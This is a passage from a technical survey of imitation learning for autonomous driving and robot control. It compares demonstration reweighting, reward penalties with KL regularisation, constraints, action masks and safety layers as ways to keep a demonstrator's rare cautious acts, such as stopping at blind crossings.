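Most of the newer work concerns robot arms and measures task completion rather than harm. *FACTR 2* (2026) comes closest to a state weight. It uses estimates of the force on the arm to divide each demonstration into free movement, the second before contact, and contact. Average progress over five tasks was 82% when the second before contact received extra weight, compared with 67% when only the contact phase did. With this weighting, a policy that already received the force estimates improved from 43% to 77% on a belt-fitting task. A weight of about 5 generally worked best, and larger weights gave no further improvement or made performance worse.

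A robot has to align a part before it touches anything, much as a driver has to slow down before reaching a junction. The labels in *FACTR 2* depend partly on what the demonstrator is about to do, so weights based on them do not depend on the state alone. Still, the results suggest that a weight with little effect on the ideal target can make a large difference to a real learner.

Designers may not know in advance which situations need more weight. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, let an algorithm set the weights of whole groups of demonstrations, called domains, such as those from one robot or one kitchen. It solves

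$$\min_\pi\max_\alpha\sum_i\alpha_i\left[L_i(\pi)-L_i(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right],$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$, the weights sum to 1, and $L_i$ is the imitation loss in that domain. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ comes from ordinary training on the original mixture. The algorithm therefore raises the weight of domains where the current policy lags furthest behind the reference. Policies trained with the resulting weights did 38% better than with uniform weights and 32% better than with weights chosen by experts.

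A domain weight acts as a state weight if the imitator's observations identify the domain. If they do not, for example because a bold and a cautious driver were recorded at the same crossings, raising one driver's weight changes the mix of behaviour the imitator learns.

*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) reduces the compute needed for the search by using a small model to find weights for a much larger one. Average success rose from 68.4% with uniform weights to 76.2%, and success in the worst domain rose from 51.4% to 68.5%. In a test without the reference policy, the algorithm gave too much weight to noisy domains that no policy could fit, and success in the worst domain fell by 14.3 percentage points.

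In principle, this approach could recover lost caution without anyone labelling it. Suppose blocked crossings form their own domain and the current policy stops at 2.3% of all crossings, whether or not the view is blocked. Its loss would exceed that of the driver's own policy by about 3.1 nats at blocked crossings and 0.01 nats at clear ones, so nearly all the weight would move to the blocked ones. However, the algorithm compares the current policy with a reference policy, which may also have lost the driver's stops through ordinary training. The two policies would then do equally badly at blocked crossings, and the algorithm would treat her caution as noise.

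Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, score individual demonstrations by their effect on results. They estimate how much the policy's expected return $J$ would change if demonstration $\xi$ received slightly more weight:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the extra weight. To do this, they run the policy, give each run a return of +1 for success or −1 for failure, and trace its actions back to the demonstrations that made them more likely. They then keep the demonstrations with the highest scores.

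One of their experiments resembles the crossing example. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, and twice as many demonstrations slid the bin as lifted it into place. The cloned policy learned only to slide. When the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, every attempt failed. Training on the demonstrations selected by CUPID restored lifting and raised the success rate to 84–88%. Methods that selected demonstrations by quality did not help, because they treated the greater variety in the lifting demonstrations as a sign of poor quality. Such a filter could also remove cautious acts.

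The bin experiment's success depended on visible failures. Every return was −1, and the scores favoured the neglected strategy. If every return had been +1, the same formula would have reversed all the scores and favoured the policy's existing habit. The car that never stops collides once in 5,000 crossings, so 100 trial crossings have only about a 2% chance of including a collision. Without one, every trial counts as a success, and the formula would tend to discard the stops. Designers could count every blind drive-through as a failure, but they would then have to decide for themselves which acts are protective.

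Other methods score demonstrations without running the policy. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) selects those that should most reduce the imitation loss on a small set of target demonstrations. On 50 simulated tasks, it did 10% better than the strongest earlier methods tested. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) counts a demonstration as useful if the policy represents its situations much as it represents those in a target demonstration and errs in the same direction on both. If the policy drives on where the target shows a stop, other recorded stops with similar views should score well. Designers could therefore favour caution by choosing careful crossings as targets, without waiting for an accident. Targets drawn at random from the driver's record would not favour caution, because only about 2 in 100 of the crossings would show a stop.

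## The case for adding a reward or penalty to imitation

Reweighting can only emphasise what is already in the record, and a careful driver's record contains almost no accidents. *ReCogDrive* (2025) describes the result, a driving planner trained by imitation that stayed close to the demonstrators' paths but still frequently collided or left the road. Distance from a path is a poor measure of danger, because a half-metre deviation that matters little on an empty road can cause a collision beside a parked van. A penalty for collisions directly gives the planner the information about danger that the demonstrations lack.

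Designers who add a reward or penalty to imitation do not have to describe good driving in full. Li and colleagues argue that a complete reward is often very hard to write, while particular things the policy should avoid are easy to state. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses imitation to teach natural driving and adds a simple reward that covers only safety.

### Adding a penalty to the discriminator's score

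Reward augmentation means adding a designer's reward or penalty to the imitation objective. This is easy in adversarial imitation, where the discriminator's score $D(s,a)$ already serves as a reward. The designers define a set $U$ of unwanted situation-action pairs and subtract a penalty $R$ whenever the imitator produces one:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a)=D(s,a)-R\,\mathbf{1}_U(s,a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_U$ is 1 for pairs in $U$ and 0 for all others. The simulator subtracts the penalties, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total. The discriminator trains as usual and never sees the penalties.

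A penalty can supply a signal that the discriminator doesn't. The car that never stops scores little or no worse on GAIL's measure, but a penalty of 2 for each blind drive-through lowers its reward by an average of 0.04 per crossing. The simulator can apply this penalty because it has the hedges' locations.

The two terms can also conflict. If the penalty makes the imitator stop more often than the driver did, the discriminator can learn to recognise the extra stops and give them lower scores. Training then tends towards a compromise between the penalty and the score that depends on $R$.

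### Tilting the demonstrator's distribution

Another version of the method makes the compromise explicit. The designers choose a reward $r(s,a)$, which is negative for a penalty, and a positive number $\beta$. In each situation, they look for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_d).$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out the solution for language models. For a single decision it is

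$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_d(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_b\pi_d(b\mid s)\,e^{r(s,b)/\beta}.$$

To see why, write out the KL divergence and collect the terms, which gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original distribution as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

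In the crossing example, let the penalty be 2 for driving through a blocked crossing and let $\beta=1$. The penalty multiplies the driver's 10% chance of driving through by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, before the division by $Z$:

$$\pi^*(\text{stop}\mid\text{blocked})=\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\,e^{-2}}\approx 0.985.$$

At clear crossings both actions have reward 0, so $Z=1$ and the imitator stops exactly as often as the driver.

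The number $\beta$ is the price, in reward, of each nat of divergence from the demonstrator. A large $\beta$ keeps the imitator close to her, and a small one gives the reward more influence. With the penalty fixed at 2, the results are:

| $\beta$ | Stops at blocked crossings | Stops at clear crossings | Collisions per million crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.900 | 0.0051 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.961 | 0.0051 | 7.9 |
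| 1 | 0.985 | 0.0051 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.0051 | 0.4 |

Removing the KL term altogether would be a mistake. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then puts all its probability on whatever earns the highest reward, a failure they call distribution collapse. For example, a car trained only to avoid driving blind could do so perfectly by never driving.

The solution has the same form as the one for weighted behaviour cloning, with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the weight $w(s,a)$. For an ideal learner, this penalty has the same effect as giving each recorded stop at a blocked crossing a weight of 7.4. Rewards have a practical advantage over weights because they apply to whatever the imitator does, including in situations the demonstrator never recorded, and because they can depend on consequences. When an action has later consequences, the formula replaces the immediate reward with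 the action value, which is the total reward expected to follow from the action. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this version, where the best policy is a reference distribution multiplied by an exponential of the action values.

Designers could therefore penalise collisions and leave the learner to discover that stopping prevents them. Since one blind drive-through in a hundred ends in a collision, a penalty of 200 per collision has the same expected effect as 2 per blind drive-through. But an imitator that drove like the driver would incur the collision penalty only once in 50,000 crossings, so it would learn slowly. Penalising the blind drive-through itself gives feedback far more often, but the designers have to know in advance that driving blind causes the collisions.

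They also need a reliable way to detect a blocked view. If the detector misses one blocked crossing in five, the imitator stops at only 90% of the missed crossings, which account for nearly two-thirds of its remaining blind drive-throughs. False alarms do less harm with a penalty this small. At a clear crossing wrongly marked as blocked, the stopping rate rises from 0.5% to only 3.6%, because the driver so rarely stops at clear crossings. The policy's input must also show the hedge. If it doesn't, the penalty averages 0.04 per crossing and raises the policy's odds of stopping by only 4%.

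### Why a reward cannot restore a dropped act

The formula starts from the demonstrator's policy $\pi_d$, but designers usually have only her recorded actions. They typically train an imitator $\pi_0$ on those actions and use it as the reference in the KL term. If $\pi_0$ has already lost the driver's caution, the penalty cannot restore it.

Suppose $\pi_0$ never stops. A reward multiplies probabilities just as a weight does, so a probability of zero stays zero. A policy that stops with any probability $q>0$ has a divergence from $\pi_0$ that includes the term $q\ln(q/0)$, which is infinite. Only the policy that always drives through has a finite score, so it remains the best however large the penalty is. *ReFORM* (2026) gives a general proof that the divergence is infinite whenever a new policy acts where its reference has zero probability. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026)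 proves the equivalent result for language models, that the best policy under this kind of objective is the reference itself if the reference has no chance of completing a task successfully.

A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability causes nearly the same problem. If the reference stops at one crossing in a thousand, the penalty of 2 raises the probability of stopping at a blocked crossing to only about 0.7%. Reaching the 98.5% in the earlier example would take a penalty of about 11. The learner also has to stop in some trials before training can reinforce stopping. If it drives through every blocked crossing, every trial receives the same penalty, and there is no better result to learn from.

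The obstacle depends on the direction of the divergence. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that the forward divergence, which puts the reference first, is finite even if the learner sometimes performs acts that the reference never performs. If the reference never stops, the divergence term for stopping with probability $q$ is $\beta\ln\frac{1}{1-q}$. With a penalty of 2 and $\beta=1$, the best policy stops at half of the blocked crossings. But data from a reference that never stopped contain no evidence about whether stopping is worthwhile, so the designers must supply that knowledge or let the learner experiment.

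A simpler solution is to keep the original demonstrations in the objective. Lu and colleagues maximise the expected reward plus the average log-likelihood of the recorded actions, weighted by $\lambda$. Those actions include the driver's stops, so an imitator that never stops scores badly. A discriminator that compares the imitator with the recordings can also restore a lost act, if it can detect that the act is missing. The impossibility result is therefore a strong reason not to use a careless imitator as the only reference, but it does not count against rewards in general.

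### Driving experiments from 2017 to 2023

Several older driving studies tested the combination. Li and colleagues reported in 2017 that a penalty for collisions and leaving the road significantly increased the distance their simulated car travelled. However, they give figures only for a different reward, one for driving faster. With that reward, the car covered an average distance of 1,227 before a collision or the end of the run, compared with 1,124 without it and 1,204 for the human demonstrator. A faster car covers more ground in a fixed time even if it is no safer, so these figures are weak evidence for a safety penalty. In experiments on turning and overtaking, Li and colleagues gave the car a constant reward at every step, which indirectly penalised crashing because a crash ended the run.

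Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*. They wanted realistic simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. They had 45 minutes of recorded traffic from a Californian highway, and used the first 15 for training and the rest for testing. In each simulated scene, copies of one policy replaced 100 of the human drivers for 20 seconds.

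The comparison method was a version of GAIL for many cars. The first modified version added a penalty to the discriminator's score: $R$ for a collision or for driving more than 10 cm off the road, and $R/2$ for braking harder than 3 m/s². A second version introduced some of the penalties gradually, as an early warning. The off-road penalty grew from zero once a car came within half a metre of the edge, and the braking penalty grew as braking increased from 2 to 3 m/s². Values of $R$ up to 5,000 were tried, and the final values were 2,000 for the abrupt penalties and 1,000 for the gradual ones.

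Both versions reduced collisions, off-road driving and hard braking. They also made the cars drive more like the humans they replaced, with smaller errors in position, lane offset and speed throughout the 20 seconds. The gradual penalties reduced these errors further. Lane changes and gaps between cars also came closer to the human data, although the designers had not rewarded either. This is probably because the human drivers rarely crashed or left the road, so simulated cars that did so were imitating badly, and the penalty corrected errors that the discriminator had not removed.

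Lu and colleagues, at the self-driving company Waymo, used far more data, over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco cut into ten-second segments. Their reward was zero while the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and it fell steadily as the car came closer. This gradual reward led to fewer failures than a reward of −1 for each collision or departure from the road. Another model estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss, which let them test the policies separately on the hardest 1% of segments.

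The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a segment in which the car collided or left the road. Progress is the distance the car covered along the route as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
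| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Cloning plus reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest segments, the combination had 38% fewer failures than adversarial imitation. Across all segments it had slightly more failures, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. It also travelled a shorter distance. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made performance worse.

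Adding the reward changed the kinds of failure that remained. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures from each method by cause. With the reward, minor side collisions fell from 16 to 8 and off-road failures from 8 to 2. Collisions caused by entering the wrong lane or merging badly rose from 0 to 7, and cases of another car hitting the imitator rose from 6 to 15. The second increase is partly an artefact, because the other cars replayed their recorded paths and could not react. But the reward did not cover lanes or traffic rules, so the imitator could learn them only from the demonstrations.

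In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) measured how much a penalty reduces simulated cars' resemblance to human drivers. They turned a limit on infractions, meaning collisions and off-road driving, into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The cars learned from 465 recorded highway scenes and 167 artificial hazards, such as a car suddenly cutting in. The hazards had no human demonstrations, so there the cars learned from the penalty alone. The displacement error in the table is the distance, after five seconds, between a simulated car and the human driver it replaced.

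| Training method | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Displacement error, ordinary scenes | Collisions, hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.89% | 4.50 m | 12.13% |
| Penalty plus imitation of recorded paths | 0.38% | 5.16 m | 3.61% |
| Penalty plus KL to a fixed imitator, in the reward | 0.38% | 15.19 m | 4.97% |
| Penalty plus KL to a fixed imitator, in the loss | 0.42% | 25.68 m | 5.08% |

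The penalty cut collisions in hazards by 70% and increased the displacement error by 15%. The improvement in ordinary scenes is less certain, because collisions there were already rare. On types of hazard absent from training, collisions fell from 11.8% to 5.0%. Increasing the penalty's weight tenfold made little difference. Raising the share of hazards in training from 50% to 70% increased the displacement error to 6.10 m without clearly improving safety.

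Unlike Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that as infractions fell, the cars drove less like the human drivers. Zhang and colleagues started with an imitator that was already fairly good in ordinary traffic, so the penalty may have had fewer imitation errors left to correct. The last two rows of the table also support keeping the original demonstrations in the objective. Using a fixed imitator as the reference instead gave similar safety in ordinary scenes, but the cars ended up three to five times as far from the human drivers' positions.

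### The penalty on hard braking

Bhattacharyya and colleagues penalised hard braking, which is a protective act in an emergency. The penalty makes sense for driving in general, since a driver who often has to brake hard is probably following too closely or not paying attention. But it applies to the braking rather than the mistake that made it necessary. If a child runs into the road, braking at 3 m/s² is far too gentle, and a car on dry tarmac can brake more than twice as hard.

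The size of the penalty also matters. It is $R/2$ for each step of hard braking and $R$ for each step in a collision. On these penalties alone, braking hard for one step is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 50 percentage points. A careful driver would brake for a much smaller risk. The simulation ran at ten steps per second, so two seconds of hard braking would incur the same penalty as ten steps in a collision. The discriminator's score rewards braking where human drivers brake, but that reward has to outweigh the penalty.

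Their convergence proof raises the same problem. It treats penalised acts as forbidden and shows that the imitator cannot recover any of them that the demonstrator performed. They reply that demonstrations normally contain no such acts, and give the example of driving off the road. That assumption is reasonable for their example but not for hard braking. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues report in a later article, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), that their best imitator of single drivers matched the human data closely except for hard braking, because it rarely took extreme actions. A penalty on hard braking would push such an imitator further from the human drivers. The same article includes a crude driver model that only drives straight, never brakes hard and has many collisions.

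Collisions fell in the 2019 experiment, so the braking penalty did not make the cars less safe overall. But the 20-second highway scenes probably contained few real emergencies, and the average collision rate would barely change if the cars lost a behaviour needed only in emergencies.

Designers still penalise braking. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists five studies with a reward or cost for braking, and classes these terms under comfort rather than safety. The review also describes penalties for situations where a collision is imminent, which discourage danger without penalising the car for braking as hard as it needs to.

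### Recent driving systems

Work from 2025 and 2026 still combines the same terms. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) uses a weighted sum of two rewards. One falls as the car's planned path moves away from a reference path, and the other is a large penalty for colliding or leaving the road or the route.

Other recent systems learn mainly by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulation and learn from their encounters. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards cars for reaching their goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It reports that these rewards alone often produce unnatural acceleration or overly sharp swerves, so it adds a KL penalty and a likelihood reward to keep the policy close to a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of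 human data* (2026) compares training with and without a similar KL penalty. Both versions learned to drive effectively, but without the penalty the policy moved steadily further from human driving throughout training. These systems use a trained model of human driving as their reference, so they have difficulty recovering any rare caution that the model has lost, as explained above.

In this form of the method, designers can adjust the policy's behaviour fairly predictably by changing the weight of the KL penalty. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore and found that a smaller weight made the driving more successful but less realistic. A weight of 0.08 gave the best balance, and the researchers used it for every other pair of cities.

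Adversarial versions are harder to control. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) reports that, in racing, changing the weight on the discriminator's reward did not effectively control the trade-off between imitation and lap time. The discriminator can also weaken the incentive to avoid a crash. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) explains that a strong discriminator gives the imitator's behaviour low scores, so the imitator loses little future reward when a collision ends the run. The proposed remedy, an adjustable version of the constant reward that Li and colleagues used in 2017, raises the reward at every step until its average reaches a chosen target.

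## The case for constraining the imitator

A constraint lets designers specify the result they want, such as stopping at 99% of blocked crossings, and training has to find how strongly to push the imitator towards caution to achieve it. If designers use a penalty instead, they choose that strength themselves and then test the imitator to see how careful it has become. Constrained imitation keeps the imitator as close to the demonstrator as the stated limit allows.

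The name "safe imitation" also covers methods without such a limit. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) trains a simulated drone to avoid unsafe regions by adding a safety penalty to the imitation loss.

### From a limit to a policy

Let $c(s,a)$ be a cost that the designers assign to each action, and let $d$ be the highest expected cost they will accept in situation $s$. They want the policy that solves

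$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[c(s,a)]\le d.$$

If the demonstrator already meets the limit, the answer is $\pi_d$ itself. Otherwise the usual method is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda\ge 0$ that acts as a price on cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_d)+\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[c(s,a)]-d\right).$$

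For a fixed $\lambda$, minimising $L$ is equivalent to maximising a reward of $-\lambda c$ with $\beta=1$. The solution therefore has the same exponential form as with a penalty, with $e^{-\lambda c(s,a)}$ multiplying the demonstrator's probabilities. The expected cost falls as $\lambda$ rises, and the right multiplier is the value at which the expected cost equals $d$, so the limit determines the strength of the penalty.

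In the crossing example, suppose driving through a blocked crossing has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the expected cost at a blocked crossing is limited to 0.01. The imitator must then stop at blocked crossings with probability at least 0.99. The driver's odds of stopping are 9 to 1 and the imitator's must be at least 99 to 1, so $e^\lambda=11$ and $\lambda\approx 2.4$. The imitator then collides twice in a million crossings, while the driver collides 20 times, and it behaves exactly as she does at clear crossings. Its divergence from her is 0.071 nats per blocked crossing.

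A penalty of 2.4 would have given the same policy. The two methods come apart when the designers are wrong about how often the reference policy stops. The table compares them for four references:

| Reference stops at blocked crossings | With a fixed penalty of 2.4 | With a floor of 0.99 | Multiplier the floor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 92% | 99% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 55% | 99% | 6.8 |
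| 0.1% | 1.1% | 99% | 11.5 |

This is the main argument for a constraint over a penalty. However, a constraint causes more unnecessary stops when the detector is wrong. At a clear crossing that the detector marks as blocked, a floor makes the car stop 99% of the time, compared with 3.6% under the earlier penalty of 2.

The limit's effect also depends on which crossings it is averaged over. The designers could instead allow blind drive-throughs at no more than 0.02% of all crossings, which is equivalent on the driver's usual roads. But on a route where only one crossing in a thousand has a blocked view, her own habits would meet that limit. The constraint would change nothing, and the imitator would still drive blind through a tenth of the blocked crossings.

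### Masks

A hard mask forbids some actions outright. It sets their probability to zero and rescales the others, so that for every action in the permitted set $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_d(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\pi_d(b\mid s)}.$$

The exponential solution approaches this policy as $\lambda$ grows without limit. A mask on driving blind makes the car stop at every blocked crossing and reduces fidelity somewhat more than the floor does. The mask allows no exceptions, so the designers must also specify when it lifts, or the car will wait behind the hedge indefinitely.

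If the reference policy never stops, rescaling fails because the formula divides zero by zero, and no finite multiplier can meet the floor. But a program that intercepts the policy's choice and replaces "drive through" with "stop" works even if the policy would never have stopped by itself. Replacing forbidden actions can therefore restore a protective act that the imitator has lost completely, whereas reweighting and penalties relative to a careless imitator cannot.

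### A safety layer with fallback manoeuvres

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, constrain an imitator whose actions vary continuously. The imitator minimises an adversarial imitation loss subject to the constraint that the car must never hit another vehicle or leave the road.

At each step, an ordinary neural policy proposes a forward and a sideways acceleration. The program then works out which actions are safe. An action counts as safe if it leaves the car at least one fallback manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop or a swerve, that would avoid a collision whatever the other drivers did. The only assumption about those drivers is a limit on their speed and acceleration.

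There are infinitely many possible accelerations, so the program divides them into a grid of boxes and tests each box. One version tests the action at the centre of the box and uses a bound on how quickly the safety margin can change. Suppose the central action leaves a margin of 2 metres in the worst case, and the margin changes by at most 4 metres per unit of acceleration. Every action within half a unit of the centre is then safe too, and the box passes if all its actions are within that distance. A second version tests the corners of each box.

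The last part of the network, the safety layer, leaves a proposed action unchanged if it falls in a safe box and otherwise shifts it to the corresponding point in the nearest safe box. The training algorithm needs a well-defined probability density, and moving every unsafe action to the nearest safe point, though simpler, would concentrate probability on the edge of the safe region. With boxes, the density of a safe action is its original density plus that of any unsafe actions the layer moves onto it, adjusted for differences in box size.

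The program also stores the latest fallback manoeuvre that passed the test, and the car carries it out if no box passes at the next step. A car that starts with a safe option therefore always has one, and Geiger and Straehle's safety guarantee follows from this.

### Why the layer belongs in training

Adding the layer only after training needs far less computation and keeps the car just as safe. But the resulting policy may imitate much worse. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's average distributions over situations and actions, and let $C$ be the largest cost of a single step. The average costs per step then differ by at most $2\varepsilon C$, so over $T$ steps

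$$|J(\pi_i)-J(\pi_d)|\le 2\varepsilon TC.$$

This holds for an imitator trained with the layer, because $\varepsilon$ measures the behaviour of the policy and the layer together. If the designers add the layer after training, $\varepsilon$ measures only the policy's behaviour.

Geiger and Straehle construct an example in which that difference causes a failure. A demonstrator always keeps a constant distance from the car in front. Her imitator occasionally speeds up by mistake and gets too close, but it has learned to drop back. A safety layer added after training keeps the imitator out of the unsafe position it has learned to recover from. The only safe action left is to pull onto the side strip, where it has never been and hasn't learned how to return, so it stays there.

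If the mistake happens at one step in a thousand, the imitator spends an average of about 5 steps of a 100-step task away from the demonstrator's position. In a 200-step task, the average is about 19. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the error because the imitator has more chances to get stuck and more time to stay stuck. In general, the error can be as large as a constant times $\varepsilon T^2C$, until it approaches the maximum of $TC$. Geiger and Straehle also prove an upper bound that grows with $T^2$.

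The same thing could happen at a hedge. A car that never stopped during adversarial training had no training in setting off again, so a layer that forces it to stop may leave it stuck there.

The comparison assumes that the demonstrator always acts safely and that the layer changes only actions she never takes. The driver who goes blind through two crossings does not meet these assumptions, though Geiger and Straehle expect the gap to be even wider for such demonstrators. The comparison also gives both imitators the same $\varepsilon$, but training with the layer may not reach it, because the layer jumps abruptly between boxes and, as Geiger and Straehle acknowledge, can make adversarial training less stable.

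They tested the method on drone recordings of about 1,500 cars on a German highway. In each simulation, the imitator replaced one car while the others repeated their recorded paths. The table gives results for the more flexible of two kinds of policy. Position errors are measured against the human driver over four seconds and scaled so that plain GAIL's error is 1.

| Training method | Crashed or left the road | Average position error |
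|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 11% | 1.00 |
| GAIL with a penalty | 11% | 1.20 |
| GAIL, layer added after training | 0% | 1.34 |
| GAIL, layer in training and use | 0% | 1.30 |

The layer removed every crash and made the imitation about 30% less accurate. The penalty, which follows the method of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, gave no improvement, and with the simpler policy it raised the crash rate from 13% to 22%. Geiger and Straehle suggest that their small dataset may be partly responsible. Training with the layer was only slightly better than adding it later, perhaps because four seconds is too short for the quadratic error to show.

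The zeros also depend on conditions that a real car would not have. The researchers removed scenes that began in an unsafe position, and the program ignored vehicles behind the imitator. Finding the safe set took about 1.5 seconds on a standard processor, which is too slow for driving, although they expect faster code to reduce this substantially. Planning for the worst that other drivers could do makes the car more cautious than people are.

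### Training a policy to need no layer

A safety layer has to run whenever the car drives, and a poor policy may trigger it constantly. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) uses a similar check during training and then removes it. After each ordinary imitation step, the algorithm takes safety steps that pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. The number of safety steps rises from one to eight during training.

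They separate the two kinds of step because the usual alternative, a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the safe region, always falls short. Suppose the demonstrator crosses a junction at 40 km/h and the limit is 30. With a penalty weight $\lambda$, the best speed $v$ minimises

$$\tfrac12(v-40)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(v-30)^2\quad\text{for } v>30,$$

which gives $v=(40+30\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. The car travels at 31 km/h when $\lambda=9$ and at 30.1 when $\lambda=99$, but no finite weight brings it down to 30. At the limit itself the penalty exerts no force, while the imitation loss still pulls towards 40. (A penalty proportional to the excess speed would not have this problem.) Larger weights also require smaller training steps, which slows learning.

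Cao and Borrelli tested the method in simulated car racing. The demonstrator was a control program that drove fast but broke the safety limits in 26% of episodes, mostly short races of up to 12 laps. The algorithm collected data by letting the imitator drive and recording what the program would have done, as Ross and colleagues proposed. An action counted as safe if a backup policy, which braked and steered towards the middle of the track, could still keep the car within bounds. No policy in the table had a safety filter when it raced.

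| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning a demonstrator with a safety filter | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty, weight adjusted during training | 12.8% | 5.178 s |
| Interleaved steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The interleaved method had about a sixth as many violations as the best penalty, with almost the same lap time. But it needed a large enough safety step, and its violation rate averaged 13% with the three smallest settings. Adjusting the penalty weight during training (fourth row) did worse than a well-chosen fixed weight, although in principle this search for the right Lagrange multiplier should end at the constrained optimum.

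Cao and Borrelli prove that their method approaches the constrained optimum under certain conditions, but they report that racing does not meet them. Only 6–7.5% of the situations used in the safety steps needed correcting, and around nine-tenths of the resulting squared change fell on situations that did not. They attribute the improvement instead to the data, because the safety steps changed how the car drove while it was collecting examples. A new policy trained by plain cloning on the data from an interleaved run had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% for one trained on the data from a cloning run.

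Even when the conditions hold, the proof covers only the situations in the training data. Cao and Borrelli therefore recommend a filter as a fallback, though adding one makes the method less appealing.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

One objection to all of these methods is that a constraint protects only the behaviours its designers could specify. A minimum rate of stopping at hedges, for example, will not preserve a driver's habit of slowing near a school if the designers never noticed that habit. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) observe in *DexDICE* that safety requirements depend on context and can be as hard to specify as a reward.

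Part of the answer is that designers can limit harms instead of prescribing acts. Geiger and Straehle's condition mentions only collisions and the edge of the road, and their program calculates when the car has to brake. The difficulty then lies in modelling the car's surroundings. Their experiment took the positions of the surrounding cars from the recordings. At a hedge that blocks the view, the program would accept driving on blind as safe unless its model allowed for a hidden car.

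A constraint also leaves the rest of the demonstrator's behaviour as the target. An ideal imitator with a floor at blocked crossings would still slow near schools as often as the demonstrator does. A real imitator may have lost that habit in training, and the floor at blocked crossings will not restore it.

Other researchers try to recover the limits from the demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* as alternating between fitting a cost function that is low for the demonstrator's behaviour and high for that of other policies, and training a policy to keep that cost within limits. But many cost functions fit the same demonstrations. A careful driver almost never brakes hard, so a fitted cost function might rule out emergency braking. *Infeasible optimization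 problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) adds that learned constraints may be more likely to conflict, so that no policy can satisfy them all.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, avoid fitting a cost by reversing the roles. Their learner maximises a reward for completing the task, and the constraint is that it stays close to the demonstrator:

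$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{KL}(\pi_d,\pi)\le\delta,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward. (They also reward the policy for keeping its choices varied.) This is the forward divergence, so the constraint rules out the car that never stops, but it excludes the car that stops at random once in a thousand crossings only if $\delta$ is below about 0.12 nats.

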